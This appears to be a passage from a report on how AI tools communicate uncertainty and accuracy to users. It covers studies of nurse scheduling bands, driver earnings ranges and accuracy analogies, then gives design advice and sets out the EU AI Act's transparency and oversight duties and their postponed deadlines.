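### Hospital staff misread the uncertainty bands

Professionals can have just as much trouble with an unfamiliar chart. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that forecasts how much nursing care a ward will need and how many staff will be absent over the next 30 days. The researchers developed it with people who do this planning. For example, they grouped the hourly forecasts into early, late and night shifts after a design session with an experienced shift planner.

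They then tested the prototype on 16 employees of one hospital (12 ward managers or assistant managers and four nurses). Everyone used three versions. One showed only the forecast line, another added a shaded band for the range of likely values, and the last also showed the previous month's forecasts beside the actual values. A note explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast.

The table gives people's average F1 scores for finding the right days. A perfect score is 1, and the score falls when someone misses a right day or names a wrong one.

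| Result | Forecast only | With band | With band and past forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days that need a change of plan | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Days with the lowest demand for care | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Days with the most absences | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Days with the least uncertainty about demand | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Days with the most uncertainty about absences | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Confidence in decisions (1 to 7) | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |

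People could read the forecasts but not their uncertainty. They looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its widest or narrowest part. If the band ran from 10 to 12 nurses on Monday and from 5 to 11 on Tuesday, this mistake would make Monday look more uncertain. People still made the mistake after reading the note.

Adding the band lowered people's confidence in their decisions by about one point. That might be appropriate if a planner had been too sure of an uncertain forecast. But most participants couldn't tell which days were uncertain, so they couldn't direct their doubt at the right ones. Confidence had no significant link with performance, although a study of 16 people could easily miss one. The past forecasts seemed to restore some confidence, but the difference was not significant, and everyone saw that version last, after the most practice.

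Some participants understood the band but saw no use for it. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??" But another would use it to arrange reserve staff for days when absences were hard to predict. Nine of the 16 wanted the tool to explain its forecasts, for instance why it had picked out a particular day.

The prototype also suggested changes to an existing schedule, with or without a short reason such as "reduction of overstaffing". People liked the reasons but accepted about as many suggestions with them (4.5 of six) as without (4.4). Eye tracking showed that the share of viewing time they spent on the schedule fell from 73% without reasons to 65% with them. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the reasons reassured people and partly replaced their own checking.

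### Seven days with a schedule tool

Most studies of uncertainty displays last less than an hour. *Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024) followed ride and delivery app drivers in four American cities as they used a tool that recommended which hours to work. The tool estimated earnings from what other drivers had made at the same times in an earlier month. Of the 51 drivers who began, 33 completed all seven days.

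The estimate had four versions. The plain one gave an average for the week and for each hour. The second replaced the weekly figure with daily ones. The third added a range from a bad week to a good one, set so that one driver in ten would fall below it and one in ten above it. The fourth kept the range but hedged the wording by giving the estimate for "a driver following this schedule" instead of "you".

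Before their first day of driving, people trusted the version with ranges more than the plain one (4.2 versus 3.3 out of 5). Chen and colleagues had expected visible uncertainty to lower trust. The difference was no longer significant during the week or at its end. With hedged wording, initial trust was no higher than for the plain version, and daily trust was 0.75 points lower than with unhedged ranges.

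Drivers with daily figures or hedged ranges were about 27 percentage points more likely to count as relying on the tool than drivers with the plain version. But the researchers also counted drivers as not relying on it if they skipped the next day's survey, so the measure partly reflects who dropped out. Each version also had only about 13 drivers. Drivers relied on the tool more after days when they earned at least as much as it had estimated.

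The interviews suggest that a range can create new misunderstandings. Three drivers said they paid more attention to the optimistic figure than to the average. One of them lost trust because he found it hard to believe that anyone could earn as little as the pessimistic figure. Another driver, who delivered by bicycle, felt that the estimates didn't fit him. The range showed how much earnings varied among other drivers, not how uncertain the estimates were for cyclists, so even a wide range would not have warned him.

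The study shows that a first impression can be a poor predictor of a display's effect after a week of use. It did not measure calibration, so it can't show whether any version helped drivers follow good recommendations and ignore bad ones.

### Do analogies help people use an accuracy figure?

*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether people ignore good advice because they don't understand what "75% accurate" means. In the main study, 281 people each judged ten loan applications, saw an AI's prediction and could then change their answer. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw that the AI was 75% accurate. A third group saw the accuracy figure along with a comparison, which said the AI was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, a COVID-19 vaccine or the punctuality of French trains.

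| Group | People | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 87 | 54% |
| Prediction and accuracy | 92 | 55% |
| Prediction, accuracy and analogy | 102 | 48% |

Neither the accuracy figure nor the analogies significantly changed how much people relied on the AI. People who saw analogies were less accurate, and every group scored below the 70% they would have reached by always following the AI, which was right on seven of the ten cases.

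People who knew the subject of their analogy well said they understood the system better, but He and colleagues did not test whether their understanding had actually improved. People rated the weather analogy 3.7 out of 5 for usefulness and the train analogy only 2.4, since few of them had experience of French trains. An analogy can also bring unwanted associations. One participant distrusted the AI because they usually distrusted weather forecasts.

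In a follow-up, 248 other people saw all three analogies and relied on the AI about equally with each. He and colleagues suspect that people overestimated their own ability, but they did not measure how participants judged it. In a pilot study, people without the AI were right only 43% of the time, so participants who knew this should have welcomed advice that was right 75% of the time. Even people who understand a figure for overall accuracy can't tell from it which of the ten predictions to doubt.

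### Design advice and the evidence for it

The table separates advice that researchers have tested from advice that is only plausible. "Tested" means an experiment compared people with and without the feature, even if the result was disappointing.

| Advice | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Word the warning as the system's own doubt | "I'm not sure, but..." helped people reject a chatbot's errors | Tested, with chatbots only |
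| Put the next step beside the warning | Planners in Rollwagen and colleagues' study didn't know what to do with uncertainty | Only plausible |
| Use a few categories instead of a chart | Question marks worked at least as well as probability curves for online workers | Tested, but not with patients or nurses |
| Offer practice cases with feedback | A session with 20 cases improved people's self-confidence and accuracy | Tested, with less effect on the use of advice |
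| Demonstrate the model's limits | Ventura and colleagues' limitations introduction | Tested, with inconsistent effects |
| Explain overall accuracy with an analogy | He and colleagues' loan experiment | Tested, with no benefit for reliance |
| Put every colour cue into words as well | Some users can't see colours or pictures | Only plausible |
| Watch intended users make decisions | Hospital staff misread the bands, and ratings often contradict performance | Well supported as a way to find problems |

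For the photograph with a reliability score of 11, an app could tell a patient, "I can't judge this photo well. Please show the mole to a doctor." A doctor can examine the lesion herself, so the app could show her the melanoma score with a note that the image is unlike the training data. As with the chatbot's hedges, the message should appear mainly when the model is more likely to be wrong.

**Amount of detail.** Some hospital staff complained of too much information, but other people lacked information they needed. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Communication in Time Series Predictions* (Karagappa, Kaur Betz and colleagues, 2024), 31 people, including staff of local health authorities, estimated probabilities from forecast charts. In about a third of the tasks, they said they didn't have enough information. They wanted to know how the shaded range related to a probability, how the model worked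 and how accurate it had been.

To serve both kinds of user, Rollwagen and colleagues suggest showing a short warning first and the details on request. Karagappa and colleagues propose letting users enter their own limit so that they don't have to read a probability off a band. For example, a hospital with 40 free beds would enter 40, and the software would calculate the chance of needing more. Neither study tested its proposal.

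After each practice case, the learner should find out whether she and the model were right. In earlier experiments described by He and colleagues, feedback on single decisions had little effect, but people relied more on a good model after seeing a summary of their own accuracy and the model's. A practice session should probably include such a summary.

Practice cases should also reflect how often the model is wrong. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, a set of 20 cases should contain about two errors. A designer who includes ten because errors are instructive may teach people that the classifier is wrong half the time. She could show the extra errors separately and state how rare they are. This precaution is plausible, but researchers have not compared the two approaches.

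**Disclosure of limits.** People can easily forget a general warning given at the start by the time it applies. The app could instead warn them when it detects a blurred photograph or an unfamiliar kind of image. It could also turn Ventura and colleagues' demonstration into a check by asking for a second photograph from a slightly different angle. Both ideas are untested. The patient should not rely on a prediction that changes a lot between the two photographs, and even one that stays the same may be wrong.

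Ventura and colleagues excluded people with colour vision deficiencies, so their results don't show how well those people can use a coloured heatmap. A designer can add patterns or labels to the colours and describe the picture in text for screen readers, such as "the prediction depends mostly on the lower edge of the mole". For a blind user, the text also has to include the warning and the next step, as in the earlier example of the medicine boxes.

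In Karagappa and colleagues' study, people who were less comfortable with numbers made larger and more variable errors with the charts. The researchers recommend removing clutter and not making users do calculations. This advice is sensible, but they did not test a simplified chart on the people who had struggled.

**Testing with intended users.** Co-design is not enough, because planners helped design the hospital prototype and their colleagues still misread the bands. A small test can reveal a problem of this size. If half of all users misread a display, there is only about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) that all five people in a test will read it correctly. If one user in ten misreads it, a five-person test will miss the problem 59% of the time, so a tool for the public needs a larger test before release.

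Test participants should explain what the display means and then make the decision they would face in real life, on cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong. A comparison group should use the same tool without the uncertainty display. Ratings of trust or usability, including the System Usability Scale, can't replace this comparison, especially for cognitive forcing, which people tend to dislike even when it reduces over-reliance.

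### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets requirements for the interfaces of AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations or professionals who use them, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. A system's instructions for use must cover its accuracy and the known circumstances that could make it unsafe and, where applicable, help deployers interpret its output.

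Article 14 requires an interface that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and stop the system.

Neither article requires a particular format, such as a confidence score or a heatmap. But if most ward managers misread a band, it is hard to argue that the band enables them to interpret the output correctly. The Act protects patients less directly. Its definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so Article 13's instructions are meant for a clinic rather than for someone checking a mole at home. Medical-device law, however, has its own rules for products used by the public.

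As of December 2026, the duties in Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply, because the EU postponed the original date of August 2026 for many high-risk systems. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports a new date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as judging creditworthiness, and August 2028 for other high-risk systems. A lesion classifier sold as a medical device would probably fall under the later date, which is meant for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the law is expected to take full effect.

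The postponement did not change the human-oversight duties for Annex III systems. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the reform mostly provided more time and left the Act's problems unsolved. Since 2 August 2026, a transparency duty in Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot, but the article does not require the chatbot to show how uncertain an answer is.
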